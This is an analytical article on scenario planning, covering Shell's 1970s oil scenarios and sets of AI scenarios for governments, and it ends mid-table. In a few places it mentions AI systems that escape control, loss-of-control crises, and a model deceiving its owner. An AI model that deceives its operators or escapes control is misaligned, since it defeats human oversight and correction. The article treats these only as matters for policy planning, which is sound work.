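# Scenario planning and narrative scenario forecasting for advanced AI

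## What a scenario is, and how the method grew from RAND to Shell

Scenario planning is a way to prepare for the future by describing several ways events could unfold and asking how one would fare in each. American military analysts developed it after the Second World War to think about nuclear conflict, and the oil company Royal Dutch Shell made it a tool of corporate strategy in the early 1970s. Governments, companies and research groups have since applied it to energy, climate and public health, and more recently to artificial intelligence (AI). Narrative scenario forecasting is a newer practice in which writers describe a single future in detail, with dates, and offer it as their best guess.

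People use scenarios when past data are a poor guide to the future. Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani (2005) argue in *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* that companies cannot easily reduce uncertainty about the outside world to one risk parameter, and that a shift in politics or industry structure can make a whole investment strategy obsolete. Advanced AI is such a case, because there are no statistics on what happens to a society when machines take over research or programming.

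### One question answered in five forms

Nobody can forecast when AI will automate software engineering without a test for "automate". For example, it could mean the date on which a large software company could do without human programmers and still ship products at the same rate and quality.

Answers tend to use a few common terms. Compute is the computing power that companies use to train and run AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled human. A system with a 50% time horizon of four hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person four hours. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as people, but definitions vary so much that "AGI by 2030" means little until the forecaster defines the term. Takeoff is the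 period in which AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability, and forecasters disagree about whether it would last months or decades.

The table answers the programming question in five forms. Every date and percentage in it is made up.

| Form | An answer in that form |
|---|---|
| Point forecast | June 2029. |
| Probability distribution | A 10% chance by the end of 2027, 50% by the end of 2030, 90% by the end of 2045. |
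| Scenario | A blockade halts chip production in 2027. Companies spend their scarce compute on serving customers and train few new systems, and human programmers keep the harder half of the work into the late 2030s. |
| Scenario set | The blockade story, beside one in which AI speeds up its own research and programmers are redundant by 2028, and another in which AI can do the job but insurers insist that a person approve every change. |
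| Narrative forecast | A quarter-by-quarter account that runs from today's coding assistants to the first large company without programmers in June 2029, and that its writers think likelier than any other story they could tell. |

A point forecast is a single value or date. A probability distribution spreads probability over the possible values or dates, which shows how unsure the forecaster is, but it doesn't describe how the outcome would come about. A scenario describes one possible future and the events that lead to it. A scenario set is a group of scenarios meant to be considered together, none of which is offered as the forecast. A narrative forecast is written like a scenario, but its writers offer it as a prediction and invite readers to grade it later. The best-known example is AI 2027, a month-by-month story published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting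 group.

These forms have to be checked against events in different ways. If programmers are still indispensable in July 2029, the point forecast was wrong, and so was at least one line of the narrative forecast. One outcome cannot refute the distribution, so a grader needs many such forecasts to check whether things given a 50% chance happen half the time. The blockade scenario is not wrong just because no blockade came, since its writer claimed only that it was plausible, meaning that it could happen, and did not say how likely it was. A reader can fairly complain that it could never have happened, or that the set of scenarios left out what did happen.

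*Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson et al., 2006) sorts scenarios by what the user wants to know. Predictive scenarios answer "what will happen?", either as a forecast or as a what-if (what happens if the blockade comes?). Exploratory scenarios answer "what can happen?", and deal either with forces outside the user's control or with the results of the user's own choices. Normative scenarios start from a target and describe how to reach it, either by adjusting the present system or by transforming it. In this scheme, a narrative forecast is predictive and the three-story set in the table is exploratory. A plan for reaching 2035 with programmers still in decent jobs would be normative.

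The scheme counts forecasts as one kind of scenario, which many planners would dispute. Jefferson (2022), who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, keeps the two apart in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*. He describes the company's scenarios as exploratory and intended to be plausible, and says they were never predictions. What Shell's success in 1973 can prove depends a good deal on how closely its early practice matched that description.

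### From nuclear war to The Year 2000

In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked mainly for the US Air Force, had to plan for thermonuclear war. No two countries had ever fought one, so he had no past cases to calculate from. Instead, he wrote out imaginary crises and wars step by step, considering at each step what either side could do next. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, recounts that Kahn made his name by arguing that such a war was possible and survivable, and that by the mid-1960s he had applied the approach to economic, social and political questions, first for governments and then for multinational companies.

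Kahn formed the Hudson Institute after he left RAND in 1961. Hudson sold RAND's methods to corporations, and Shell was among its early clients, according to *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'* (Turnbull, 2022), a history of British energy policy that draws on Pierre Wack's papers and on government archives. Kahn gave three-day seminars at which he was the only speaker. He preferred metaphor and historical analogy to statistics, and he promised clients that they could actively construct futures rather than merely wait for them.

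Kahn's main statement of the civilian method is *The Year 2000* (1967), written with Anthony Wiener. They treated scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events, useful for drawing attention to causes and to the points at which someone could decide differently. The book starts from a "surprise-free" projection, which extends long-term trends that already seem established, such as economic growth and the accumulation of scientific knowledge, for thirty-three years without wars, collapses or miracles. Kahn and Wiener did not think a future without surprises was likely. They used the projection as a baseline and varied it systematically, describing worlds that grew more integrated, turned inward, or fell into greater disarray. Later planners, including Shell's, also used a baseline with deliberate departures from it.

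A parallel tradition developed in France, where the philosopher Gaston Berger called his approach *prospective*. He and Bertrand de Jouvenel treated the future as something to choose as well as to anticipate. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) contrasts the American school, which came to attach probabilities to outcomes, with the French school, which concentrated on what ought to happen. Shell's planners knew both approaches but followed neither, and their first requirement was that a scenario be plausible.

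Companies listened to Kahn because, according to Fosbrook, corporate planners had lost faith in forecasts by the end of the 1960s. They thought forecasts relied too heavily on recent economic data to capture social and political change. One former planning director at Shell UK recalled that the energy industry had invested heavily in chemicals and nuclear power because of growth forecasts and ended up with chronic overcapacity. When Hudson launched a study of the "corporate environment" in December 1969, it promoted scenarios as training in judgement for people who had come to rely on calculation.

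By then, Shell had taken part in a Hudson exercise. Andersson (2021), whose history *Ghost in a Shell* uses the scenario archive at Oxford, dates it to 1967 and says its purpose was to test whether growth could go on for ever. It produced two scenarios. The standard one, which Shell renamed the Belle Epoque, had free trade, continued growth and no general shortage of raw materials. In the other, the "world of internal contradictions", producing countries constrained supply, Western governments responded with regulation, and the oil companies declined as the great coal companies had.

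### What Shell's planners worked out about oil

In 1965 Shell introduced the Unified Planning Machinery, a computer-driven system that planned every stage from the oilfield to the filling station six years ahead. Wilkinson and Kupers, who both worked at Shell, report that it often went wrong even within those six years. In the same year Jimmy Davidson, head of planning for exploration and production, put a company veteran named Ted Newland in a cubicle at the London headquarters and told him to think about the future. According to Turnbull, Newland's study of the year 2000 found that the world would need another 110 million barrels of oil a day by then, and that the industry was unlikely to supply them without provoking serious political tension.

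Pierre Wack had tried scenarios at Shell's French subsidiary before he joined Newland in London in 1971. He described the work in two articles for the *Harvard Business Review*. The first, *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), remains the main source for how the planners reasoned. His French experiment combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce and whether France would open its oil market, which favoured national companies. Two outcomes for each gave four scenarios. Wack came to think they were nearly useless because they combined doubts that every manager already had and led to obvious, conflicting advice.

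The first group-wide set, in 1971, had the same defect. One scenario continued existing trends without surprises. In another, the producing governments tripled their tax on each barrel when the Teheran Agreement, which fixed their share, came up for renegotiation in 1975. A third halved economic growth, and the last moved demand from oil to coal and nuclear power. The scenarios covered a wide range and each was internally consistent, but Shell's top managers could not see what to do with them. Wack did not blame fear of uncertainty, since these managers staked millions on exploratory wells. When drilling, they could use geological theory to judge the odds, but the scenarios presented uncertainties without a theory for judging them.

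So the planners asked what each government would want. Iran could spend whatever it earned, but its reserves would begin to shrink in the second half of the 1970s, and the number of years they would last fell quickly in every 1971 scenario. It would therefore gain by raising the price and perhaps by pumping less. The companies expected Saudi Arabia to produce 20 million barrels a day by 1985, which would have brought in more money than it could usefully spend. The surplus would have sat in foreign banks and lost value to inflation and devaluation, whereas oil left in the ground would have kept its value. If Indonesia, with its large population and pressing need for funds, had owned Saudi Arabia's reserves, supply might have kept up with demand. Wack concluded that no exporter had both ample reserves and ample capacity to absorb the income, so none had a motive to produce as much as the forecasts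 required.

Meanwhile, demand was rising. The consuming countries' imports had long grown by about one million barrels a day each year, then by about two million, and the planners expected much larger increases from the middle of the decade. American natural gas production had levelled off, nuclear plants were arriving too slowly, and Japan's demand for oil was rising by about 20% a year. The planners expected spare capacity to disappear just as the owners of the remaining oil gained good reasons to hold it back. This argument didn't depend on the owners being hostile to the West, and Wack wrote that in Iran's place "we would behave the same way."

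This reasoning depends on distinguishing what is uncertain from what Wack called predetermined, meaning events that have already happened but whose consequences have yet to unfold. His example was heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows of the rain knows that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares several days after that. In Shell's case, the disruption of the oil market was predetermined, like the flood, but how governments and companies would react to it was uncertain.

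### How they put it to the managers

In September 1972 the planners showed top management six scenarios in two families. The A family assumed a supply crisis around the 1975 renegotiation and varied the response. Private enterprise coped, governments took control of energy markets, or neither solved the problem and an energy crisis followed. The B family assumed that enough oil would somehow be found, and the planners used it to show managers what that assumption involved. B1 required about ten years of low growth, which no electorate would tolerate. B2 had producers and consumers muddling through with great foresight on all sides. B3, the "three-miracles" scenario, required explorers to find very large reserves in every oil province at once, though Shell's staff put the chance at 30% for each province individually. It also required exporters to willingly exhaust their only asset, and a world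 so calm that nobody would want spare capacity.

Three of the six scenarios, then, were included largely so that readers would disbelieve them. Wack says the planners considered the A family the most likely outcome. This differs considerably from Shell's general practice as Wilkinson and Kupers describe it, in which planners avoid preferring one scenario over another. The planners used the 1972 set to argue for a conclusion that was close to a forecast.

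The planners thought as much about how to persuade their audience as about oil. Turnbull found that after an earlier presentation had left executives unmoved, Wack and his colleagues withdrew to a monastery at Lurs, in the south of France, to work on persuasion. Wack and Newland resolved there to frustrate the senior executives for four or five days, until the tension broke and they could absorb the logic of the scenarios. Turnbull compares this technique to those of cults. As a result of the September presentation, management extended scenario planning to the central offices and the larger operating companies, and decided to warn the governments of the main consuming countries. Shell also asked its refining and marketing companies to check their strategies against two of the A scenarios, using B2 as a sensitivity test.

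A disappointment then shaped what Wack later taught. Long meetings with the next layer of managers went well, but within months he judged that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on what they had heard. He explained this by supposing that each manager has a "microcosm", a mental model of how the business world works, and chooses among the options it allows. A manager whose model is built on forty years of steadily growing demand will be interested to hear about a supply crisis but still order another refinery. The planners therefore had to change the model itself, which better documents would not do. They needed to learn what each manager worried about and build the scenario from those concerns.

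The planners attempted this in the 1973 scenarios. They dropped the B family and made the disruption their baseline, where Kahn had used "surprise-free" growth. For managers who still hoped for a delay, they added two "phantom" scenarios in which the disruption came five or fifteen years late. Five years was roughly the time needed to bring a new plant into service, and fifteen the time needed to pay it off. Managers could use these scenarios to estimate how much Shell would regret having prepared too early. The planners also adapted the message to each audience. They told exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions, and told refiners and marketers that theirs was about to become a low-growth industry, in which a year or two of rising demand would no longer rescue a premature investment.

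### Record and legend

In October 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, Arab producers cut output and imposed an embargo, and the price of oil quadrupled within months. Shell (2013), the company's own account of its forty years of scenarios, describes Shell's decision makers as "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it." Many management writers repeat the claim in stronger forms, and some go as far as saying that Wack predicted the crisis.

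The planning documents show a more modest achievement. Jefferson quotes a Shell paper of January 1971 whose writers could not conceive of oil above $2.75 a barrel by 1975, or above $3.50 by 1985. The scenario book of January 1973 set out the six scenarios from the previous autumn. All three A scenarios included a break in price and supply before 1980, but in the most extreme, "Energy Crisis", the price rose only to $6.15. By January 1974 the posted price of Gulf crude was above $11. Shell's planners had the direction and the mechanism right, but they expected the crisis about two years later than it came, and the price in their worst case was little more than half the actual price.

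Other oil companies also foresaw problems with supply. Andersson notes that a 1967 BP study foresaw OPEC, the exporters' organisation, constraining supply, and Turnbull notes that companies other than Shell warned Western governments of shortages. Wilkinson and Kupers, who interviewed almost every surviving veteran of Shell's scenario team, concede that they have "no solid examples" of Shell anticipating developments better than other companies, including the oil crises. Their concession is persuasive because they are former insiders who admire the practice and had every reason to find such an example.

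Shell's warnings were also partly self-interested. A report of May 1973, known inside the company as the Pink Book, set out a single crisis scenario and urged consuming countries to save energy, partly to weaken the producers' bargaining position. Wack and others took it to Western capitals in October. Turnbull argues that Shell hoped this would discourage both nationalisation by producers and interference by governments at home. Andersson goes further and treats the scenarios mainly as instruments of influence, with which Shell presented itself as the guardian of a world market. Both readings give reason to doubt that the planners were only trying to broaden people's thinking, though neither makes the analysis of Iran or Saudi Arabia wrong.

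It is harder to establish what Shell did differently once the crisis came. Wack says that it decentralised further, so that each national company could respond to its own conditions, and that managers from Finland to New Zealand already shared a language for what was happening. He gives no figures for comparing Shell's investments with those of its rivals. Turnbull reports that Fosbrook doubted the scenarios affected operations at all, but disagrees because Wack's papers show some influence on the company. Andersson finds that from 1974 onwards planners interviewed Shell's managers to turn their attention to exploration outside OPEC. The clearest early effect on investment turned out badly. Davidson recalled that Newland's work led directly to Shell's entry into coal and nuclear power, and in 1973 the company bought half of Gulf General Atomics, a maker of gas-cooled reactors. It gave up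 its share in 1981 after concluding that the reactor could not be built profitably.

Jefferson is Wack's sharpest critic from within the team. He criticized Wack in a 2012 article and again ten years later. He describes Wack as a formidable presenter and, like Newland, an incorrigible optimist. He quotes a 2011 email in which Davidson wrote that the scenario work was not a one-man show, that the people who did the research and much of the thinking deserved credit, and that Wack rarely praised his staff. The October 1974 scenario book contrasted a "New Belle Epoque" of restored prosperity with a "World of Internal Contradictions". Wack and Newland took the first seriously, while most of their colleagues thought the second more realistic. Jefferson also faults the pair for ignoring warnings of trouble in the Middle East before the 1979 Iranian revolution and for preparing too late for the price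 collapse that followed the second oil shock. He remarks that the title of an admiring profile of Wack, "The Man Who Saw the Future", regrettably proved untrue.

Jefferson's testimony also has limits. He arrived in January 1974, after the events behind the legend, and several of his best stories are about his own foresight. He recalls privately guessing that oil would cost $10 to $12 a barrel in the later 1970s, and having a hunch on a transatlantic flight in March 1976 that the Shah would fall. The evidence for these stories is mostly his word, as the evidence for the 1972 meetings is mostly Wack's. Jefferson is more reliable when he quotes dated planning books, and one of those dates casts doubt on Wack's account. Wack's 1985 article presents the 1973 scenarios under the heading "The Rapids" and compares Shell to a canoeist who hears white water around the bend. Jefferson traces the term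 to a colleague, Gareth Price, and to the planning book of October 1974, a year after the embargo. An admiring profile of Wack in the magazine strategy+business says he coined it in 1975. If either date is right, the most famous image of Shell's foresight was coined after the embargo.

Jefferson objects more to Wack's reputation than to scenarios themselves. He credits scenarios with influencing real decisions, mostly decisions not to do something. In 1975 he used them to persuade Shell's chemicals planners that an apparent recovery was only customers refilling their stocks, and in 1981 he used a scenario called "Hard Times" to argue successfully against expanding refineries in Europe. This fits Wilkinson and Kupers's view that scenarios about a particular project or country improved decisions directly, while global ones did so "only indirectly".

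Wack himself claimed that the scenarios changed how managers thought, and the best evidence for this is his estimate that a third of the decision centres had begun to act before the crisis. He thought the 1973 scenarios worked better because they addressed managers' deepest concerns, but he did not estimate by how much. He also admitted that the events of October soon convinced any managers who still had doubts.

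## Driving forces and critical uncertainties in sets of AI scenarios

Wack gave up on crossing two uncertainties after his French experiment, but the two-by-two grid became the standard way to build a scenario set. Other Shell planners wrote the handbooks. Peter Schwartz, who led the company's scenario team in the 1980s, set out eight steps in *The Art of the Long View* (1991). Kees van der Heijden, who also ran scenario work at Shell, put more weight on long interviews with managers in *Scenarios* (1996). In *Scenario Thinking* (2011), George Wright and George Cairns turned the procedure into a workshop routine. Planners call the method intuitive logics because participants use their own judgement, rather than equations, to decide which causes matter and how they connect.

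### A regulator builds a grid

An imaginary national AI regulator must decide, in late 2026, how many technical staff to hire and which legal powers to request. It begins with a focal question, which ties the scenario exercise to a decision and a date. "What staff and powers will we need by 2031?" is a suitable question because the regulator can act on the answer, and because a new law and a round of recruitment would take up most of those five years. "What is the future of AI?" is too broad, since almost any fact might bear on it.

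Next, the participants list the driving forces that could change the answer. Schwartz starts with forces close to the organisation, such as its budget and the companies it supervises, then moves to wider ones, including the price of chips, new training methods, court rulings on liability, trade controls and public anger about lost jobs. The list soon runs to dozens of items. Wright and Cairns have the group link the items with cause-and-effect arrows until they form a handful of clusters, then write two extreme but believable outcomes for each cluster by the end date.

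The group then ranks the clusters by impact, which is how much the difference between the two outcomes would matter to the focal question, and by uncertainty, which is how little anyone can say about which outcome will happen. A force with high impact and low uncertainty, such as the continued spread of AI through ordinary businesses, goes into every scenario as background, much as Wack treated the flood on the Ganges. The group drops forces with little impact. Forces that rank high on both scales are the critical uncertainties, and the regulator's group chooses two of them as axes, the pace of capability growth and the concentration of control over the most capable systems.

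Both ends of each axis need a concrete definition. At the slow end of the first axis, the best systems of 2031 do about a week of skilled work at a time, and a person has to check it. At the fast end, they carry out research projects that would take a team a year. On the second axis, control is concentrated if three companies or fewer run all the strongest systems on their own computers. It is dispersed if dozens of developers have comparable systems and some release open-weight models, which anyone can download, alter and run. The group then writes a story for each of the four combinations, including how the world got there.

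In the slow, concentrated world, which the group calls Utilities, three companies rent out dependable systems that improve about as much each year as cars do. Their rivals ran out of money after a stock market fall in 2028. The regulator polices prices, outages and terms of access, much as a telecoms regulator does, and the main risk is that it grows too friendly with the firms it oversees. In Workshops, where progress is just as slow but control is dispersed, the same market fall pushed customers towards free open-weight models, which thousands of small firms now adapt for hiring, lending and tutoring. No single system is very dangerous, but the regulator receives far more complaints than its staff can handle. It needs local inspectors, and it needs powers over the businesses that use AI more than it needs powers over developers.

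The Gatehouse scenario combines fast growth with concentrated control. Two companies have automated most of their own research and widened their lead, and their governments treat them as strategic assets. The regulator has only two sites to visit, but it may be refused entry, and few of its staff would understand what they saw there. It needs a legal right to halt training runs and engineers with security clearance. In the Flood scenario, a cheap training method leaks in 2028, a dozen developers catch up within months, and some publish their models. Licensing developers achieves little once copies are running on private machines around the world, so the regulator spends its budget on helping hospitals and banks withstand attacks.

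If all four scenarios had required the same staff and powers, the group would have picked the wrong uncertainties and would have had to go back to its ranking.

The last step is to choose signposts, observable events that indicate which scenario is unfolding. For pace, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) propose two in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models drafted and researchers checked and revised. One is an AI system that completes software projects of several weeks on its own, and the other is AI systems doing more than half of AI research. They argue that either event should make planners revise assumptions that rest on longer timelines. For concentration, the regulator could watch how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) reports that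 this delay was around three months. In one of its scenarios, where two American companies dominate, the delay is about eighteen months. A delay that grew past six months and kept growing would point towards Gatehouse or Utilities.

### Objections to the grid

Each corner of a scenario grid has to describe a world that could exist, but some corners can be impossible when the axes move together. If faster progress depends on ever larger data centres, it also brings concentration, so Flood, which combines fast progress with low concentration, could not happen. The Government Office for Science runs into this problem. It asks for independent axes in its glossary, but lists in an annex how each of its own six uncertainties tends to accompany the others. For example, capable systems encourage arms races and so go with less cooperation between countries, and insecure systems earn less autonomy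 and so displace fewer workers.

Wright and Cairns suggest trying all four combinations and choosing another axis if any combination makes no credible story. The axes can pass that test without being statistically independent. Correlation makes some combinations less likely, but this doesn't matter if the writers claim only that their scenarios are plausible. Planners can also reject a combination too soon. For the UK Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), developed in 2023, experts judged that high capability fitted best with controlled access, because the most capable models would need the most computing power. The office's 2026 edition reports that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed despite rapid progress. A regulator who had dismissed Flood in 2023 because the experts thought it less coherent would have had reason to reconsider.

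Another complaint is that grids deal only in extremes. The Government Office for Science described its own paired outcomes as "an unrealistically binary simplification" and defended them as a temporary device, needed to cut the number of combinations before writers put the detail back. It scores its scenarios from 1 to 5 on each axis, which allows for intermediate outcomes, but the scores are less exact than they look. In the 2026 edition, the Slow Burn scenario has a 3 for distribution and access in the narrative and a 2 in the annex that compares it with its predecessor. The office's remark that the real future could pass from one scenario into another is a better defence of extremes. If so, policymakers can treat the corners of the grid as places that events may move towards and away from, without expecting to end up in one.

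The objection that two forces cannot stand for dozens is harder to answer. The regulator's grid leaves out whether very capable systems will do what their operators intend, although Gatehouse could be prosperous or catastrophic depending on the answer. If the writers added disobedient systems to one of the stories, readers could not tell whether the disaster in it came from the pace of progress, the concentration of control, or the disobedient systems, which the other three stories lack.

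More axes would solve this, but each one doubles the number of combinations, so three axes give eight worlds and five give thirty-two. The British team of 2023 started with 27 uncertainties and grouped them into five. They then used morphological analysis, which checks whether outcomes are consistent with each other, to reduce the thirty-two combinations to thirteen. Finally, experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative for policymakers.

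Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, try to remove personal judgment from this last step. They study four kinds of crisis: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological attacks that use AI, and cyberattacks that use AI. For each kind, they fix three yes-or-no axes in advance and look for a published scenario that fits each combination, preferring the more severe one where several fit. In a pilot, they rated which government capabilities each scenario called for. The ratings varied as much within one kind of crisis as between kinds, so they conclude that the axes matter more to planners than the threat labels. The evidence is weak because the team did the rating itself and covered 13 of 65 capabilities, each at most twice. They also admit that a different team would have chosen different axes and produced a different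 scenario space. Their method makes the bias in that choice visible to readers but doesn't remove it.

### Which axes AI scenario writers choose

Schwartz allowed for scenarios along one, two or three axes. The OECD's *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (2026) uses one: how capable AI becomes by 2030, described with the OECD's own indicators of AI capability. Its four scenarios are Progress Stalls, Progress Slows, Progress Continues and Progress Accelerates, each with variations. According to The Northlines, an Indian newspaper, AI systems in Progress Stalls can quickly do a range of tasks that take people hours, but they still make things up and rely on people for detailed prompts and review. A government that uses the set has to make its own assumptions about who owns the systems and how people react to them.

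The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) uses the classic two-by-two grid, with the advance of AI on one axis and the development of workers' skills on the other. It is meant for companies planning investment and recruitment. In the most hopeful scenario, Supercharged Progress, breakthroughs come exponentially and most people are ready to use them.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, places five scenarios on the same two axes as the imaginary regulator: the speed of AI progress and the concentration of development. It warns that it has not defined these dimensions precisely and that each scenario's position is approximate. CFG made a first selection with its staff and fellows and got feedback from an independent group of experts, rather than deriving the stories mechanically from the four corners. The axes help readers see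 how the resulting scenarios differ.

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (RAND, 2025) presents eight scenarios that vary in how centralized AGI development is and which countries gain from it. A summary on the Romanian site geopolitic.ro (2025) describes three. In "The New '90s", centralized development strengthens the United States while others trail behind. In "Cold War 2", decentralized development helps US rivals, above all China. In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction leads the world to halt AGI development. Which countries gain is an outcome, whereas intuitive logics would use a cause as the axis and let the outcome emerge from the story. RAND's choice ensures that the set includes both an American victory and an American decline. But the writers then have to explain endings that are already fixed, and writers can usually find reasons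 for such endings.

| Set | Purpose | Axes | Scenarios | Likelihoods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, developed in 2023 | Let UK policymakers test policies against AI futures to 2030 | Capability; ownership and access; safety; use; global cooperation | 5 | No; experts judged each one plausible |
| Government Office for Science, 2026 | The same, as a shared baseline for all departments | Capability; distribution and access; security; adoption; labour displacement; global cooperation | 5 | No; outside the project's scope |
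| OECD, 2026 | Give governments a baseline for analysing AI progress to 2030 | Progress in capability | 4, with variations | Presents all four as plausible |
| RAND, 2025 | Make policymakers think about AGI and world power | Centralization of AGI development; geopolitical outcome | 8 | No figures in its summary, which calls the effects "perhaps unlikely but significant" |
| CFG, 2025 | Support policy planning with varied starting points | Speed of progress; concentration of development | 5 | Selected for plausibility and variety |
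| Mengesha and colleagues, 2026 | Find out what a government must be able to do in an AI crisis | Three per kind of crisis, out of six: concentration, type of harm, self-improvement, autonomy, intent, legitimacy | 28 | No; the authors leave out weights on purpose |

Capability, or the speed at which it grows, is the most common axis. Writers who leave it out have usually assumed high capability. RAND asks how AGI would affect the balance of power, so its scenarios are premised on serious attempts to build it. Similarly, when officials at the British health department adapted the 2026 set, they fixed capability at a high level because they were asking how the health service would use and govern advanced AI. They kept other uncertainties as variables.

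Sets of AI scenarios rarely give the speed of takeoff its own axis. They usually place it at the top of the capability scale, as in the OECD's Progress Accelerates and the British scenario Take-Off. This hides a dispute about speed that Sarma and colleagues treat separately. Forecasters who agree on what AI will be able to do in 2028 may still disagree about whether the next leap would take months or decades, and the difference matters to planners. Mengesha and colleagues do separate takeoff from capability, with an axis for whether AI has begun to improve itself recursively, but they use it only for loss of control.

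Concentration appears nearly as often, but it can mean the number of companies at the frontier, the number of countries, the price of access, or the openness of the models. The British sets combine all of these on one axis. The 2026 scenario Transformation Economy has the lowest possible score for distribution and access because two American companies dominate the market, yet AI in it is affordable for most uses. An official worried that small firms would be priced out would draw the wrong conclusion from the score.

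None of these sets has a separate axis for alignment, meaning whether AI systems pursue the goals their operators intend. The British security axis comes closest, but it combines disobedient systems with criminal misuse of obedient ones. These problems need different remedies, because keeping a model's weights secret hinders thieves but doesn't stop a model from deceiving its owner. Mengesha and colleagues distinguish intended from unintended harm in three of their four kinds of crisis. For the fourth, loss of control, they instead vary concentration, type of harm and self-improvement.

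Diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy, is an axis in the British sets and one of the three main points of dispute that Sarma and colleagues identify, alongside capability and takeoff. In the other sets it appears mostly in the stories. The British team split its 2023 axis after reviewers objected that it confused how widely people use AI with what happens to their jobs. Labour displacement now has its own axis, so the 2026 set includes one scenario where heavy use of AI leaves employment stable and another where it leads to unemployment on the scale of a recession.

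Geopolitics directly shapes the RAND and British scenario sets. Public opinion appears much less often. The Government Office for Science treats it as one part of adoption, though it concedes that trust could be among the most important influences on whether people use AI. The moral status of AI systems hardly appears. It is included in 2023 as a "wildcard", a possible but unlikely shock, in which people attached to their AI assistants campaign for the assistants to be treated better.

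The office left out action by the British government so that departments could add their own policies and see what changed. It said in 2023 that nobody should expect the government to do nothing until 2030. The omission suits that purpose, but it makes the scenarios gloomier than a forecast would be. The 2023 team also deliberately left out any future that was largely favourable.

### How the older sets have aged

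The low end of the 2023 capability axis described systems limited to "call and response" under human oversight, improving gradually. By 2026 the most capable systems had passed that level. The Government Office for Science cites measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, in which the 50% time horizon on software tasks rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours in February 2026. These measurements are weak evidence about messier work, as the office points out, but agents that plan and carry out long tasks are no longer limited to call and response. The office kept the scale but redefined its ends. A capability score of 1 now means systems substantially better than those of 2026, and the scenario once called AI Disappoints has become Slow Burn, because the office no longer thinks AI is likely to disappoint conclusively. The same score therefore describes very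 different worlds in the two editions, so a department that tested a policy against the old score of 1 would need to test it again.

CFG's scenario The Plateau has become outdated faster because it gives dates. In it, models in 2026 still struggle with basic reasoning, and a shortage of data holds back progress. Actual 2026 systems are uneven, but the British office reports that they outperform experts with doctorates on some open-ended science questions. Progress could still level off, and in the office's own Slow Burn it slows after 2028, but The Plateau would need a new opening to be used now.

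The 2023 team treated it as fairly certain that a few large companies would stay at or near the frontier. This has mostly held, but the list has grown. The office named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in 2023, and added xAI and three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, in 2026. Leading developers in two rival countries, with open models close behind, look more like the decentralized conditions of RAND's "Cold War 2" than like its "The New '90s", although the office still credits the United States with a decisive lead in compute. Because RAND's stories begin with a technology that may not exist yet, events in 2026 can make a story more or less apt but cannot refute it.

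Perhaps the most questionable change is the removal of Unpredictable Advanced AI, a 2023 scenario with top scores for capability and openness, the lowest score for safety, and a 2 for use. The office merged it into Take-Off because both dealt with systems that escape control, but Take-Off has restricted access and heavy use. In the 2026 set, every scenario with a capability score above 1 scores 3 or less for distribution and access, and every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more scores at least 4 for adoption. The set has no counterpart to the imaginary regulator's Flood, or to a world of highly capable systems that most organisations barely use.

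Both omissions fit poorly with the office's own evidence. Open models were catching up during a period of fast progress. Only about one in four British firms used AI in 2026, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees did. Consumers had moved faster, with around 800 million people using ChatGPT each week by late 2025, and firms may follow them. The office lists high capability with low adoption among the possibilities its scenarios don't cover. A department worried about that case would benefit from revisiting the old scenario.

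None of the 2023 scenarios scored above 3 for international cooperation. The 2026 edition has one, Augmented Growth, in which allied countries share safety standards and cooperation scores 5. Yet the evidence for cooperation had worsened in the meantime, as the United States had turned to a policy of growth first and both it and Britain had refused to sign the declaration of the 2025 AI summit. The office added the scenario to balance risks with opportunities, so its inclusion does not mean that cooperation had become likelier. Competition between companies has also affected their safety promises. Mengesha and colleagues note that Anthropic's policy of February 2026 makes any slowdown conditional on verifiable measures by its rivals, which fits the link between racing and neglected safety that the office built into Take-Off.

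Publication adds further delay. The first British set is dated January 2024, but the office published it in April 2025. In between, DeepSeek released a system trained at a fraction of its Western competitors' costs, so departments reading the scenarios for the first time were reading about a market that had already changed.

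## Internal consistency, tested by morphological and cross-impact analysis

The British team reduced thirty-two combinations of outcomes to thirteen by testing them for internal consistency, meaning that all parts of a scenario could hold together. The test checks only how the parts fit one another, so a scenario can pass and still be improbable or implausible. A scenario in which every leading AI developer stops training new systems in the same week, each for an unrelated reason, contains no contradiction but is very improbable. A scenario with data centres that need no electricity could also pass, but it is implausible because such data centres could not exist. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) also distinguishes consistency, probability and plausibility in this way.

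An inconsistent scenario has no chance of coming true, however likely its parts are. For example, a scenario for 2031 cannot have three companies controlling all the best models if anyone can download a model just as good, though either is plausible alone. Writers can overlook such a contradiction in a story with dozens of assumptions. Morphological analysis identifies pairs of assumptions that exclude each other, and cross-impact analysis estimates how each event would change the odds of the others.

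### Ruling out pairs

The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed morphological analysis at the California Institute of Technology in the late 1940s. *Applications of General Morphological Analysis* (Álvarez and Ritchey, 2015) traces its spread from engineering design to policy analysis and creative writing, with examples from about 80 articles. An analyst divides a problem into parameters, lists the values each could take, and checks whether each pair of values could occur together. The imaginary AI regulator might describe 2031 with four parameters.

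| Parameter | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task the best systems complete alone | A day | A month | A year |
| Access to the best systems | Anyone can download them | Customers rent them | Developers keep them in-house |
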